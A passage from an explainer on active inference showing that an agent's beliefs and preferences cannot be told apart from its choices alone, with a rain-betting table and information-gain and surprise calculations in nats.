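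The separation fails when the preference multiplies the model of the future, as in the gamble, where a stronger dislike of the terrible outcome made the agent more confident about a fair coin. It also fails if a modeller requires all four standard formulas to agree when the sensor is noisy, because the preferences must then match the forecast.

#### Acting to make it true

Every active inference formulation in the table passes this test except the steady-state density, where a match is guaranteed however the agent behaves. The test is weak on its own because some beliefs are also self-fulfilling. For example, the agent's prediction that it will move with probability 0.524 comes true because the agent acts on it, but it is still a good forecast and changes whenever the agent learns something relevant about its options.

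### What choices can't reveal

A modeller can answer these questions by inspecting the equations, but someone observing an animal may have only its choices to go on. Junker and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis: "Any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief). If Lewis is right, an observer can't deduce an agent's beliefs from its desires, or its desires from its beliefs.

The difficulty is greatest when the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. Suppose an agent bets on tomorrow's weather. Each bet pays *x* pounds if it rains and *y* pounds if it stays dry, and the agent always prefers the bet with the larger value of 0.75*x* + 0.25*y*. An observer could explain this in at least three ways:

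| | Probability of rain | Value of £1 in rain | Value of £1 in dry weather | Probability × value, in rain and in dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects rain | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Has no idea | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Expects dry weather but needs money more in rain | 0.25 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 and 0.25 |

We cannot distinguish the three agents by their choices between bets of this kind, because the probability of rain and the value of money in rain appear only as a product. The same is true if the agents minimise expected free energy, with the values in the table as log preferences. If they will see the weather whichever bet they choose, the information gain is the same for every bet and doesn't affect their choice. All three agents even choose any given bet with the same frequency.

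An observer can learn more by offering each agent a chance to find out the weather without betting. The agent with no idea would gain 0.693 nats of information, so it would put up with a larger inconvenience than the other two, which would each gain 0.562. But the observer still can't use this offer to distinguish the agent that expects rain from the one that expects dry weather. The inference also assumes that the agent gives information exactly the weight it has in the formula for expected free energy, and the observer can't confirm that from choices among bets.

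Evidence other than choices can help separate an agent's beliefs from its goals. If it rains, the surprise is 0.288 nats for the agent that expected rain and 1.386 nats for the agent that expected dry weather, so an observer who could measure how startled each agent was could infer what it had believed.
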